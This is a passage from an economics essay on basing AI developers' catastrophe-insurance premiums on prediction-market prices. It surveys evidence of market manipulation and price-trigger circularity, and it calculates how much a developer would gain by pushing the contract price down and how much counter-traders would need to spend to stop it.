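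A manipulator may need less than $44,000. The same report describes a CNN segment about the next Speaker of the House that relied on a Kalshi market with only $16,000 of total trading. Order books in markets of similar size suggested that a few hundred dollars could move the price by ten percentage points. That estimate counts only posted orders, and other traders might step in to trade against the manipulator. When Rothschild and Pennock traded on Intrade and Betfair, they found many times more money available to trade than the order books displayed.

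Most election markets are small. ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* counts 39,820 Polymarket accounts that had bet on that year's congressional races. Four-fifths of the markets had fewer than 100 participants, and ten accounts had placed 17% of all the money bet. ACDC considers 87% of the markets open to manipulation, because people had bet less than $10,000 on them or very few traders held the contracts.

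These cases involve buying, but a developer would have to sell, which takes more money than buying when the price is low. Suppose bidders have offered a total of $300 for catastrophe contracts at 1.5 cents each. To fill all their orders, a developer has to sell 20,000 contracts and lock up $19,700. That is still a tiny amount for a company whose premium changes by $100 million with each one-cent change in the price.

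### Ten seconds before the close

The most convincing evidence of manipulation comes from a Polymarket contract, traded since February 12, 2026, that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Anyone holding the contract can try to make it pay by buying Bitcoin just before the period ends. This is both settlement manipulation of the contract and price manipulation of Bitcoin, since the trader moves the price in one market to collect money that depends on it in another. A developer would be doing much the same thing if it sold catastrophe contracts to lower their price and reduce its premium.

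In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched, net orders for Bitcoin in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract was priced near even and a small change in Bitcoin's price could decide the result. In those close periods, about a quarter of the last-second price change reversed within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news should last.

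Dai and his colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second orders, about 1,600 in all, and compared them with normal ones.

| Contract price just before the close | What happened | Normal periods | Large late orders against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near even | Underdog won | 41% | 65% |
| Favourite at 90% to 100% | Favourite lost | 1% | 34% |

Large late orders can change the result whatever their purpose, so the table alone does not prove intent. The orders could have come innocently from dealers who had sold the contract and were buying Bitcoin as a hedge, but dealers have almost nothing to hedge once the result looks certain, and they would normally build up a hedge over the whole period instead of in one burst at the end.

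Polymarket's trades are public, so Dai and his colleagues could also see who profited. They identify 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. In the suspicious periods, those accounts made $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The 821 accounts broke even the rest of the time, but this pattern is weaker evidence of manipulation than it seems, because the researchers chose the accounts for having profited in the suspicious periods. Lucky traders chosen that way would also tend to do no better than average at other times.

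A rule change provided a better test. On August 14, 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds instead of the price at a single instant. Orders in the final ten seconds could then move the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the burst of late orders largely disappeared. News about Bitcoin kept arriving, so it is a poor explanation for the earlier bursts. Under the old rule, late orders had risen by only about 7% in Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which gave ordinary trading more time to determine the result.

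All this happened even though the market for the contract was tiny compared with the Bitcoin market that traders were pushing. In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 of the $1 contracts, against $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. A price-linked premium could easily reverse these proportions, with $100 million depending on each one-cent change in the price of a market that holds far less. But the Bitcoin traders had the advantage of needing to move the price for only a few seconds.

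### What can a case prove when the motive is hidden?

Trading records can show that a price was wrong without showing why. The Intrade records show that one account kept the price away from Betfair's on election night. A government charging a premium based on Intrade's price would have needed to know only that, because an honest Romney supporter with $7 million would have distorted the premium just as much as a manipulator. The trader's motive matters more for deciding whether to punish them.

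But even this conclusion depended on comparing Intrade's price with Betfair's. Without that comparison, Intrade would have looked calm on election night, as if traders saw no reason to change their minds. Manipulators who succeed in markets with no such comparison may never be suspected. A catastrophe contract, for example, might trade on only one exchange, and no election result would follow to show who had been right.

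Guesses about motive have often rested on thin evidence. In August 2026 a firm admitted that its poll on the Los Angeles mayoral race was fake. *Fake Poll Scandal Has All the Earmarks of a Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Dayen, 2026) treated the poll as a way to rig prediction markets, but *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) reported that it might have had nothing to do with them. In November the *New York Times* raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) found that the trader's wider history suggested explanations other than insider trading.

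The Bitcoin study could go further because the same situation recurred thousands of times and the reward for manipulation changed on known dates. A catastrophe market would not produce thousands of results, but the reward could still vary. If a premium depended on prices in March and not in April, investigators could check whether selling rose in March and stopped in April, which would not happen if traders were acting only on their honest opinions about AI risk.

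A developer would have a more believable defence than Trader B had. Many people who build AI systems sincerely think a catastrophe is very unlikely and might sell at 2 cents even if no premium depended on the price. Trades that make no sense even on the developer's own view of the risk would reveal manipulation, such as selling at 1 cent on the exchange that sets its premium when buyers on another exchange are offering 1.5 cents.

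## What goes wrong when a rule is tied to a market price?

A rule tied to a market price gives people a reason to manipulate the price, but it can also fail when nobody does. If a high price on a catastrophe contract would lead the government to reduce the danger, honest traders will take that into account, and the price may stay too low to trigger the action.

Financial markets have a long history of people moving prices to influence payments that depend on them. Knowledge about rules that change the honest price comes mostly from theory and laboratory experiments.

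### Payments that depend on a published number

For decades, payments on many mortgages, business loans and derivatives depended on LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Each day a panel of large banks stated the interest rate at which they could borrow from other banks, and LIBOR was the average of the middle half of their answers. The same banks held derivatives whose payouts depended on LIBOR, and their traders asked the colleagues who submitted the answers to raise or lower them. During the 2008 financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier.

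Dropping the extreme answers limited the damage one bank could do but didn't prevent it. Suppose 16 banks answer and LIBOR is the average of the middle eight. If a bank in the middle switches to a very low answer, that answer is dropped, but one that had been dropped as too low takes its place in the average. If the new answer is 0.02 percentage points below the one it replaces, LIBOR falls by an eighth of that, or 0.0025 points. On a $10 billion derivative, this is worth $62,500 over three months. Anthony Lee Zhang, in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, puts interest rate derivatives at over $100 trillion, measured by the sums on which payments are calculated.

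Barclays paid American and British authorities about $450 million over LIBOR in 2012, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015. Individuals were harder to punish, because a bank could honestly defend more than one rate. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the submitted rates were false. It would be hard to prove that answers to Trout's expert survey were false for the same reason.

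Moving a market price takes real trades, but some traders seem willing to make them. The VIX is an index of how much traders expect American share prices to swing over the next 30 days. Cboe, the exchange that owns it, calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Investors can also trade futures and options on the VIX itself. Bloomberg View's *VIX manipulation!?* (2017) explains that these settle at a value computed from an auction of S&P 500 options. Some of the auctioned options pay only if share prices move very far, and few people trade them, so a small order can change their prices. The formula also leaves out any options beyond a run that nobody has bid for, so one well-placed bid can bring several more into the calculation.

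Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading jumped at settlement, but only in the "out-of-the-money" options (those that would pay nothing at current share prices) that the VIX formula uses. The jump was larger for options with more influence on the index. Griffin and Shams tested whether investors were buying these options innocently, to replace expiring VIX positions. After several tests, including a comparison with a European index that settles differently, they concluded that manipulation fits the evidence better. Cboe disputed this and said that they had not considered the full range of explanations, according to Fortune (2018).

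Harbourfront Technologies' *VIX Manipulation* (2024) summarises a thesis by Manuel Leininger, who estimates that errors in the settlement value caused $4.7 billion of distortions between June 2011 and August 2018. Customers gained $91 million from these errors. If both figures are right, the distortions were about fifty times the gains.

The courts have not settled whether anyone manipulated the VIX. In January 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of two lawsuits against Morgan Stanley, Barclays and others. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Barclays Duck Appeal Over VIX Manipulation Claim* (2026) reports that one investor had sued too late and the other had not adequately alleged an injury.

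Kumar and Seppi (1990) modeled this kind of manipulation for futures that settle in cash. A trader with no special information buys futures, then buys the underlying asset to raise the price at which the futures settle. A simplified version shows why this can pay. Suppose the trader holds F futures, and each unit of the asset he buys raises its price by λ. If he buys z units, he gains λzF on the futures and overpays by λz² for the asset. His profit is

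λz(F − z)

which is largest when he buys half as many units as he has futures. A developer's premium gives it a stake of the same kind. With $10 billion of cover, it gains as much from a one-cent fall in the price as someone who has sold 10 billion catastrophe contracts.

In Kumar and Seppi's model, manipulators' profits fall to zero as their number grows. This may not protect a government, because manipulators in the model have to acquire their stake by trading futures, whereas a developer gets its stake automatically with its insurance.

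### When traders expect the government to act

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe next year is 4%, and a contract pays $1 if one happens. The government has announced that if the contract trades at 3 cents or more, a regulator will impose safety measures that cut the risk to 1%. If traders expect the measures, the contract is worth 1 cent, but at that price the regulator does nothing. If they expect no measures, it is worth 4 cents, and the regulator acts. In both cases, traders are wrong about what the regulator will do.

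The problem affects a wide range of risks. The table assumes that the measures always cut the risk by three quarters.

| Risk without measures | Fair price if traders expect no measures | Fair price if traders expect measures | Consistent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | 2 cents, no measures |
| 4% | 4 cents | 1 cent | None |
| 8% | 8 cents | 2 cents | None |
| 16% | 16 cents | 4 cents | 4 cents, measures |

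No price is consistent for any risk from 3% up to 12%. In practice the price might hover around 3 cents, with traders unsure whether it would end above or below the threshold. That price is fair if the risk is 4% and the regulator has a one-in-three chance of acting, but also if the risk is 8% and the chance is five in six. An official who saw a price of 3 cents couldn't tell from it whether the risk was 4% or 8%.

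Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analysed this problem for decision-makers who use prices but are not bound by a fixed rule. In one example, a company's board would replace a bad chief executive. A middling share price might mean that the chief executive is bad and traders expect the board to replace him, or that he is not quite bad enough to replace. In their model, traders know the company's true condition, while the decision-maker has only the price and a rough estimate of that condition. If the estimate is too rough, no price is consistent with the decision it would lead to. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, where dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

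Better inspections can solve the problem. In the AI example, a price of 1 cent could mean that the risk is 1% and the regulator will not act, or that it is 4% and he is about to reduce it to 1%. If his inspections are accurate to within 1.5 percentage points, he can tell these cases apart and impose the measures when the risk is 4%, despite the low price. The price is then correct. More generally, Bond and colleagues show that the error in the decision-maker's estimate has to be less than half the effect of his action. A government with a catastrophe market would therefore still need inspectors, and it would have to let them act when the price was low.

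Bond and colleagues also propose a second contract, which pays $1 if the regulator acts. If the catastrophe contract trades at 1 cent and the second contract trades near $1, traders expect the regulator to act, and the underlying risk must be about 4%. If the second contract trades near zero, the risk is 1%. In their model, a regulator who sees both prices always makes the right decision, even with no information of his own. But a developer would then have a second price to manipulate.

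Acting on prices can also discourage the research that makes them accurate. Suppose a trader discovers that the risk is 4% when everyone else thinks it is 1%. Normally she could buy contracts at 1 cent and expect to gain 3 cents on each. But if her buying alerts a regulator who cuts the risk to 1%, her contracts are worth only what she paid. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that speculators may trade less on what they know when the government learns from the price. This weakens Hanson's argument, which relies on trading profits to pay for research.

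### Bank bonds that turn into shares

Regulators have faced similar problems with banks. After 2008, several economists proposed that banks issue bonds that turn into shares when the bank's share price falls to a set level. The bank would then owe less just when it was in trouble.

*Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) shows how tying a rule to a market price can make two different prices consistent with the same facts. In an example adapted from the paper, a bank has assets worth $2.8 billion and a billion shares. It owes $1 billion on bonds that convert into another billion shares if the share price is $1.50 or less. If traders expect no conversion, a share is worth $1.80 and the bonds don't convert. If they expect conversion, a share is worth $1.40 and the bonds convert.

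Now suppose the assets are worth $2.4 billion and conversion would create only half a billion shares. A share is worth $1.40 without conversion, which is low enough to trigger it, but $1.60 with conversion, which is too high to trigger it. As in the AI example, no price is consistent.

Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, concluded that there is exactly one consistent price only if conversion at the trigger moves no value between shareholders and bondholders. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in the proof and showed that there can be a single price when conversion hurts shareholders, the case in which Sundaresan and Wang had found several. The correction doesn't solve the problem for rules under which conversion helps shareholders, which are the ones that resemble the AI example.

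Manipulation is especially hard to correct when two different prices are consistent with the rule. Someone who pushes the share price from $1.80 to below $1.50 triggers the conversion, which makes the low price correct, so other traders have no reason to push it back up. Sundaresan and Wang note that bondholders would want the bonds to convert early while shareholders would want to delay or avoid conversion, so both might try to manipulate the price. A catastrophe contract could also have two consistent prices if triggering the rule made a catastrophe more likely, for example because restrictions drove the work to less careful developers.

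### Testing price triggers in the laboratory

By 2018, every contingent convertible bond that banks had issued used accounting figures instead of market prices to trigger conversion, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018). Evidence on price triggers therefore comes from the laboratory. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) reports on 34 sessions with 424 students. In each session, ten traders exchanged an asset with an underlying value between $2 and $8. In some sessions, a median price below $5 automatically triggered a conversion that raised or lowered the asset's value by $2.

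The bonds should have converted whenever the underlying value was below $5. In the version where conversion raised the value, the trigger was wrong 58% of the time when the underlying value was between $4.40 and $4.99. This version matches the AI example, because the action moves the fair price back across the threshold. In the version where conversion lowered the value, the trigger was wrong 67% of the time for underlying values between $5.00 and $5.59. Errors were much rarer further from the threshold, although theory had predicted problems over a range of about $2.

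Circularity probably doesn't explain all these errors. To give people a reason to trade, Davis and colleagues made the asset worth 60 cents less to four of the ten traders, and no trader knew which group they were in. When the underlying value was close to $5, some traders couldn't tell which side of the threshold it was on. Prices also averaged about 20 cents too low when no conversion was possible, which is enough to cause some errors near a threshold.

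In other sessions, students playing regulators saw the median price and decided whether to convert. Their errors were spread over a wider range of values. When conversion raised the value, they were wrong 34% of the time just below $5 and 50% of the time just above it. Davis and colleagues then added a market on whether the regulator would act, which Bond and colleagues had proposed as a remedy. Prices became somewhat more accurate, but the regulators made about as many errors as before.

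Inspections can also fail to help if traders misjudge what the regulator knows. In a second experiment, with 234 students, Davis and Prescott (2017) gave regulators a 50% chance of seeing the underlying value. The Cleveland Fed reports that traders tended to act as if the regulators always saw it, and the resulting prices misled regulators who had not seen it. When conversion raised the asset's value, a fixed trigger produced fewer errors than regulators did. When conversion lowered it, regulators usually did better. If the result carries over to AI, a government would do better with a fixed threshold than with an official who judges mainly by the price.

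### Using a price as an alarm

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed using the price of credit default swaps to regulate large banks. These contracts insure a lender against a borrower's failure to repay, so they resemble catastrophe contracts more than shares do. If the cost of insuring a bank's debt rose above a set level, the bank would have to raise money from its shareholders. If the cost stayed high, the regulator would examine the bank and, if its debt was at risk, replace the management and wipe out the shareholders' investment.

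Under this plan, a bank is examined before it faces the harshest penalties, so a false price alone could not destroy a sound bank. It could still force the bank to raise money it didn't need. Sundaresan and Wang also argue that credit default swaps are a poor trigger for convertible bonds. As long as conversion would protect the bank's other lenders, insurance on those lenders' debt stays cheap. By the time it becomes expensive, the losses may be too large for conversion to help.

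A false price can also become true because people act on it. Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel published a model in 2008 in which a speculator with no information profits this way. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 if it makes a good investment and $8 if it cancels the investment. The speculator borrows shares and sells them. The manager takes the falling price as bad news and cancels the investment. The shares are then worth $8, and the speculator buys them back for less than he sold them for. The strategy works only by selling, because someone who bought shares to encourage a bad investment would own shares in a company that had wasted its money.

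Manipulating the price of catastrophe contracts can change policy in a way that hurts the manipulator's own position. A developer that sells contracts until the government relaxes its rules makes a catastrophe more likely, so the contracts it sold are more likely to pay out. Someone who buys contracts until the government imposes safety measures makes a catastrophe less likely, so his contracts lose value. Manipulation is therefore profitable only if the gains outside the market exceed these losses, as they might for a developer that benefits from relaxed rules. A threshold rule could also make developers the victims of manipulation, since a speculator could bet against a developer's shares and then buy enough catastrophe contracts to trigger costly restrictions on the company.

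### Bets that are refunded

Another way to avoid the circularity is for the exchange to refund every trade if the regulator imposes safety measures, so the contract counts only if the regulator does nothing. In the example with a 4% risk, the fair price is then 4 cents whether or not traders expect the measures. Economists call these conditional decision markets, because each price forecasts what will happen if someone makes a particular decision.

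But the refunds can let traders lie without losing money. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers, A and B. Separate markets forecast whether the project will finish on time under each developer. She will hire whoever has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. A trades at 60 cents and B at 80. An expert agrees with B's price but thinks A should be at 70 cents. If he trades honestly, the manager hires B and he earns nothing, because his bets on A are cancelled and he sees no profit in B. So he buys A up to 70 cents and pushes B below that. The manager then hires A, who he thinks is the worse choice. He expects to profit on A, and his false bets on B cost him nothing because she cancels them. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the standard scoring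 rules can't prevent this when the decision follows the highest price.

The same thing could happen in a conditional catastrophe market, where the exchange refunds bets if the regulator acts. Suppose the risk is 4%, the price is 2 cents, and the regulator acts at 3 cents. A trader who buys until the price is 2.9 cents expects to profit. If she keeps buying until it reaches 4 cents, the regulator acts and she only gets her money back. So she stops at 2.9 cents, and the regulator does nothing about a 4% risk. The refund also lets someone who wants restrictions on AI push the price above 3 cents for free. A developer that holds the price below 3 cents could lose money, because its bets stand.

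In theory, the decision-maker can restore honest betting by sometimes choosing at random, so that every bet has some chance of counting. For AI, this would mean sometimes imposing no safety measures on a system that traders considered dangerous.

Teschner and colleagues tested how often people exploit the refunds. Each trader saw two urns of 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black, and bet on whether a ball drawn from each urn would be black. The computer then drew from the urn with the higher price and cancelled the bets on the other. In half the rounds, a trader could expect to earn more by getting the computer to choose the worse urn. The worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both urns and nobody had a reason to lie. The difference is small given that manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

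The people in this experiment traded alone. Teschner and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 186 people in pairs, but the results are too imprecise to support their conclusion that adding a second trader eliminated manipulation. In the first experiment, manipulation added about 6 points to the combined error in the two prices. In the second, the estimated effect was slightly below zero, with a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction, so an effect as large as the first could easily have gone undetected. The traders also had no stake in the decision outside the market, whereas an AI developer would.

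### What a smooth premium avoids

A price-linked premium also affects the risk, because it encourages developers to take more care. But the effect can be gradual. Suppose the risk would be 4% if there were no premium, and developers reduce it by half a percentage point for each cent on the price. The fair price in cents, p, must then equal the risk as a percentage:

p = 4 − 0.5p

The only price that matches the resulting risk is about 2.67 cents. At that price, developers take just enough care to bring the risk down to 2.67%, so both the price and the premium are correct. There is only one such price because the risk falls steadily as the price rises. Under the threshold rule, the risk drops abruptly from 4% to 1% when the price reaches 3 cents, so no price matches the risk.

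Prescott suggests a similar solution for bank bonds. Under his "sliding" rule, the number of new shares changes gradually with the share price, and in his example this leaves only one consistent price.

A smooth formula does not prevent circularity if developers respond to it in large steps. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of cover would cancel a training run if its premium reached $300 million a year, and cancelling would cut the risk from 4% to 1%. The premium reaches $300 million at a price of 3 cents, which lies between the two risk levels, so the circularity returns. Bond and colleagues mention a similar result by Urs Birchler and Matteo Facchinetti, in which the problem remains if acting at all has a fixed cost, even when the regulator can choose how strongly to act. If many developers cancelled at different prices, each step would be small and the problem would mostly disappear.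 Charging the same premium across a band of prices would bring it back, because the premium would jump at the edge of each band.

Another advantage of a smooth premium is that it works with ordinary contracts. The exchange doesn't refund these, so a developer that pushes the price down can lose money on its bets.

The premium still gives the developer a reason to push the price down, whatever the price is. If restrictions apply only above 3 cents, a developer gains nothing by moving the price from 2 cents to 1.8 cents, but escapes every restriction by moving the price from 3.1 to 2.9 cents. Under a smooth premium on $10 billion of cover, either change saves it $20 million a year.

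## Could an AI developer profit by pushing the price of catastrophe down?

A developer gains from a lower price only if the trading that lowers it costs less than the premium it saves. In the invented example from earlier, a developer has $10 billion of cover for one year and a true risk of 2%. If it sells until the price falls from 2 cents to 1 cent and keeps it there, its premium falls from $200 million, which matches the true risk, to $100 million.

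In a thin market where nobody trades against it, the developer would spend less than $40,000 to get this saving. But counter-traders, who buy because they think the price is too low, could wipe out the gain with about $17 million. They have a large advantage because the developer must lock up $99 for every dollar they spend.

### If nobody trades against the developer

Suppose the market runs on the logarithmic rule. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, defines what each trader receives: the score of the price she leaves behind, minus the score of the price she found. The score is b times the natural logarithm of the probability that the price gave to whatever actually happened. A developer that moves the price from p₀ down to p₁ therefore ends up with

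- a loss of b × ln(p₀/p₁) if there is a catastrophe
- a gain of b × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if there isn't

The developer has to put up the possible loss in advance, so b × ln(p₀/p₁) is also its outlay, or about $693,000 with b at $1 million. If the year passes without a catastrophe, the developer gets it all back plus about $10,150. Weighting the two results by the true probabilities gives

expected loss = b × [p₀ ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))]

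The second logarithm is negative because it represents the gain. In the example, the developer has a 2% chance of losing $693,147 and a 98% chance of gaining $10,152, so its expected loss is about $3,900.

The developer also gives up what the $693,000 would have earned elsewhere, about $34,700 at 5% a year, which brings the total cost to $38,600. It saves roughly $2,600 for every dollar of that cost.

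The developer would not stop at 1 cent, because pushing the price down to 0.1 cents would cost about $191,000 in total and save $190 million. In a market this thin, the developer would sell until the price was close to the lowest the exchange can quote.

The cost is proportional to b, so the operator could defend the price by choosing a larger b. To make the fall to 1 cent unprofitable, b would have to be about $2.6 billion. Hanson shows what this would cost the market's sponsor. If traders eventually become sure of the outcome, the sponsor's expected payment is b times the entropy of the starting probabilities:

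−b × [p₀ ln p₀ + (1 − p₀) ln(1 − p₀)]

At a starting price of 2 cents, this comes to 9.8% of b, or about $254 million. The government would spend more to protect the premium than the $200 million it collects from this developer, and in a year with a catastrophe it could lose over $10 billion on the market alone. It would therefore make little sense to provide a subsidy large enough to stop a developer without other safeguards.

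### If counter-traders buy

Suppose the market has an order book, and the developer keeps the price at 1 cent with a standing offer to sell, as Trader B did with his offers on Obama. Anyone who thinks the chance is 2% can buy from it. If they are right, the developer receives 1 cent for each contract and pays out an average of 2 cents, losing 1 cent per contract.

If counter-traders buy N contracts and the sum covered is C, the developer saves C × (p₀ − p₁) on its premium and expects to lose N × (p₀ − p₁) on its trades. The price difference cancels, so, ignoring the cost of capital, the developer expects to profit as long as N is smaller than C, however far it pushes the price. With $10 billion of cover, counter-traders would have to buy 10 billion contracts, at a cost of $100 million, to remove the gain.

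At exactly 10 billion contracts, the developer's trades cancel out its insurance. It pays the government a $100 million premium and collects $100 million from the counter-traders. If a catastrophe happens, the government pays $10 billion on the developer's behalf, and the developer pays $10 billion to the counter-traders. This leaves it no better off than a firm with no insurance. The honest premium of $200 million equals the average loss it covers, so on average a fairly priced policy is worth the same as no policy.

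The cost of capital makes the developer give up much sooner. For every contract it sells at 1 cent, it must lock up the other 99 cents until the end of the year. If that money could have earned 5%, holding each contract costs 4.95 cents, on top of the expected trading loss of 1 cent. The $100 million saving then pays for only about 1.68 billion contracts. In general, with a cost of capital r, the break-even number is

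N = C × (p₀ − p₁) / [(p₀ − p₁) + r(1 − p₁)]

Counter-traders can buy 1.68 billion contracts for about $17 million. To sell them, the developer has to lock up $1.66 billion in collateral. This costs it about $83 million in forgone returns on the collateral, but only $17 million in expected losses to the counter-traders.

This advantage comes from the low price. A buyer at 1 cent can lose only 1 cent per contract, while the seller can lose 99 cents, and the exchange requires each side to deposit the most it can lose. At 50 cents, both sides would deposit the same amount.

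The developer could choose a different target price, but this wouldn't help it much.

| Price the developer defends | Premium saved | Contracts sold at break-even | Collateral the developer needs | What counter-traders pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 cents | $20 million | 0.39 billion | $0.38 billion | $7.0 million |
| 1.5 cents | $50 million | 0.92 billion | $0.91 billion | $13.8 million |
| 1 cent | $100 million | 1.68 billion | $1.66 billion | $16.8 million |
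| 0.5 cents | $150 million | 2.32 billion | $2.31 billion | $11.6 million |
| 0.1 cents | $190 million | 2.76 billion | $2.75 billion | $2.8 million |

A bigger push saves the developer more, but it also makes the contracts cheaper for counter-traders. A price near 1 cent is about the hardest for them to overcome. Reversing a smaller push takes less money, but they also have less to gain from it. They expect to make about 11% buying at 1.8 cents, compared with 100% at 1 cent.

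The developer doesn't have to know in advance how many people will trade against it. It can offer 100 million contracts at 1 cent, which would cost it at most about $6 million if it sold them all, and watch how fast they sell. It can continue if few people buy, or stop and let the price recover if buyers take everything within an hour. Counter-traders therefore protect the premium mainly by making a developer expect to fail, and $17 million is a stronger deterrent if the developer can see beforehand that it is available to trade against it. That money may be harder to find than the sum suggests, because buyers must accept a 98% chance of losing their whole stake.

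### What does it cost to lock up money?

The $17 million figure depends heavily on the 5% cost of capital. At 10%, counter-traders would need only $9 million. At 1%, they would need $50 million, and if locking up money cost nothing, they would need the full $100 million.

Exchanges are changing their rules in ways that could help a developer. *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Kalshi's clearing house, which holds traders' collateral and guarantees their payments, set up a framework for accepting US government bonds as collateral instead of cash. The framework accompanies a planned expansion into single-stock futures. If an exchange did the same for catastrophe contracts, a developer that already held such bonds could pledge them and keep collecting the interest. It would give up only the difference between that interest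 and what the money could earn elsewhere.

Kalshi has also asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, for permission to lend customers money to trade event contracts. The request excludes bets on sports, culture and what people will say in public (Hoffman, 2026, *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*). It would let a few large traders post less than full collateral (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*). If a developer had to put up 20 cents per contract instead of 99, its capital cost at 5% would fall to 1 cent per contract, and counter-traders would need $50 million instead of $17 million to defeat it.

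A clearing house would have good reason to refuse such terms for a catastrophe contract. It normally protects itself by demanding more collateral as a position loses value. But a catastrophe could raise the price from 1 cent to nearly $1 in a day, and the developer that owed the money might have caused the disaster.

### Can developers afford it?

The leading developers could afford the $1.66 billion in collateral. It would take about 1% of the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Alphabet, which owns Google, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment between July and September (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026), and at that rate it spends $1.66 billion in three days. OpenAI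 was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, or $1.66 billion about every two weeks (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

Setting aside the cost of capital, a developer could afford the $9.9 billion of collateral needed to sell 10 billion contracts, so a government can't count on developers running out of money. In Smart and colleagues' terms, a developer could easily own most of the money in a catastrophe market.

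But these companies don't have idle cash. Alphabet spent more cash on property and equipment than its operations generated, and Rijo reports that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the same quarter. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Investors who buy shares to fund a company's growth expect a return far above 5%. If a developer's cost of capital is 15%, counter-traders would need only about $6 million to make the scheme unprofitable.

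The saving is also small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports $10 billion for OpenAI. At those rates, either company takes in $100 million in less than a day. An executive might reasonably decide that the saving wasn't worth a scandal. But the saving grows in proportion to the cover. With $100 billion of cover, a one-cent fall would save $1 billion a year, the developer would need $16.6 billion of collateral at the break-even point, and counter-traders would need $168 million.

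### One day or a whole year?

All of this assumes the developer has to hold the price down all year. If the government set the premium from the price on a single day, the developer could sell contracts the day before and buy them back the day after.

Pushing the price down for a day would cost a developer almost nothing if the market used an automated market maker and no one traded against the developer. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader's total payment depends only on the starting and ending prices. A developer that pushes the price from 2 cents to 1 cent and then back to 2 therefore recovers its $693,000 outlay, minus any trading fees. It also loses the return it could have earned on that money in a day, about $95.

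Counter-traders would also lose most of their advantage. The developer would still lose about 1 cent on each contract by selling at 1 cent and buying back at 2, but locking up 99 cents for one day would cost it only about a hundredth of a cent. It would break even at 9.9 billion contracts, so counter-traders would need $99 million instead of $17 million, and would need it on the exchange that day. The developer's risk is that buying back billions of contracts in a hurry might push the price well above 2 cents.

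If the premium depended on the average price over the year, pushing the price down for one day would save only 1/365 of $100 million, or $274,000. To get most of the saving, the developer would have to keep its collateral in the market and push the price down again whenever it recovered.

In a thin market, the developer would still profit. Suppose other traders undo a quarter of the push each week, roughly the pace that Rasooly and Rozzi measured on Manifold in the first week. With b at $1 million, the price rises to 1.25 cents and the developer pushes it back to 1 cent, 51 times in all. (This ignores the natural fall in the price of a dated contract as its deadline approaches.) The developer's expected losses and capital costs for the year would be about $424,000, and it would save around $88 million. Averaging makes manipulation roughly eleven times as expensive as a single unopposed push,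 but it can't make up for a lack of traders who push the price back.

### One price for the industry or one for each firm?

If a single contract covers a catastrophe caused by any AI system, every developer's premium depends on the same price. Suppose five developers each have $10 billion of cover. When one of them pushes the price down by a cent, each of the five saves $100 million. In the thin market described above, one developer could spend $38,600 and cost the government $500 million.

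Free-riding matters only when counter-traders are active. One developer acting alone would stop after selling 1.68 billion contracts, when counter-traders had spent $17 million. The five together would break even at 8.4 billion contracts, when counter-traders had spent $84 million. If counter-traders were willing to spend $40 million, the group would still gain by holding the price down, but no single developer would. The five would have to agree on how much each should sell and trust one another to do it. This need to coordinate gives the government some protection, though less if one developer holds most of the industry's cover, because that firm gets most of the benefit from its own trades.

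The alternative is a separate contract for each firm, such as "a system built by developer X causes at least $10 billion of damage this year". A firm-specific price would reward each developer for its own care, whereas with a shared price most of the reward for one firm's safety work goes to its competitors. Separate contracts would also set developers against each other. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects the same effect in his survey if the government ignores each developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The developers could all pay less by agreeing to report low risks, but each gains by reporting high risks for its competitors, which Trout describes as a prisoner's dilemma.

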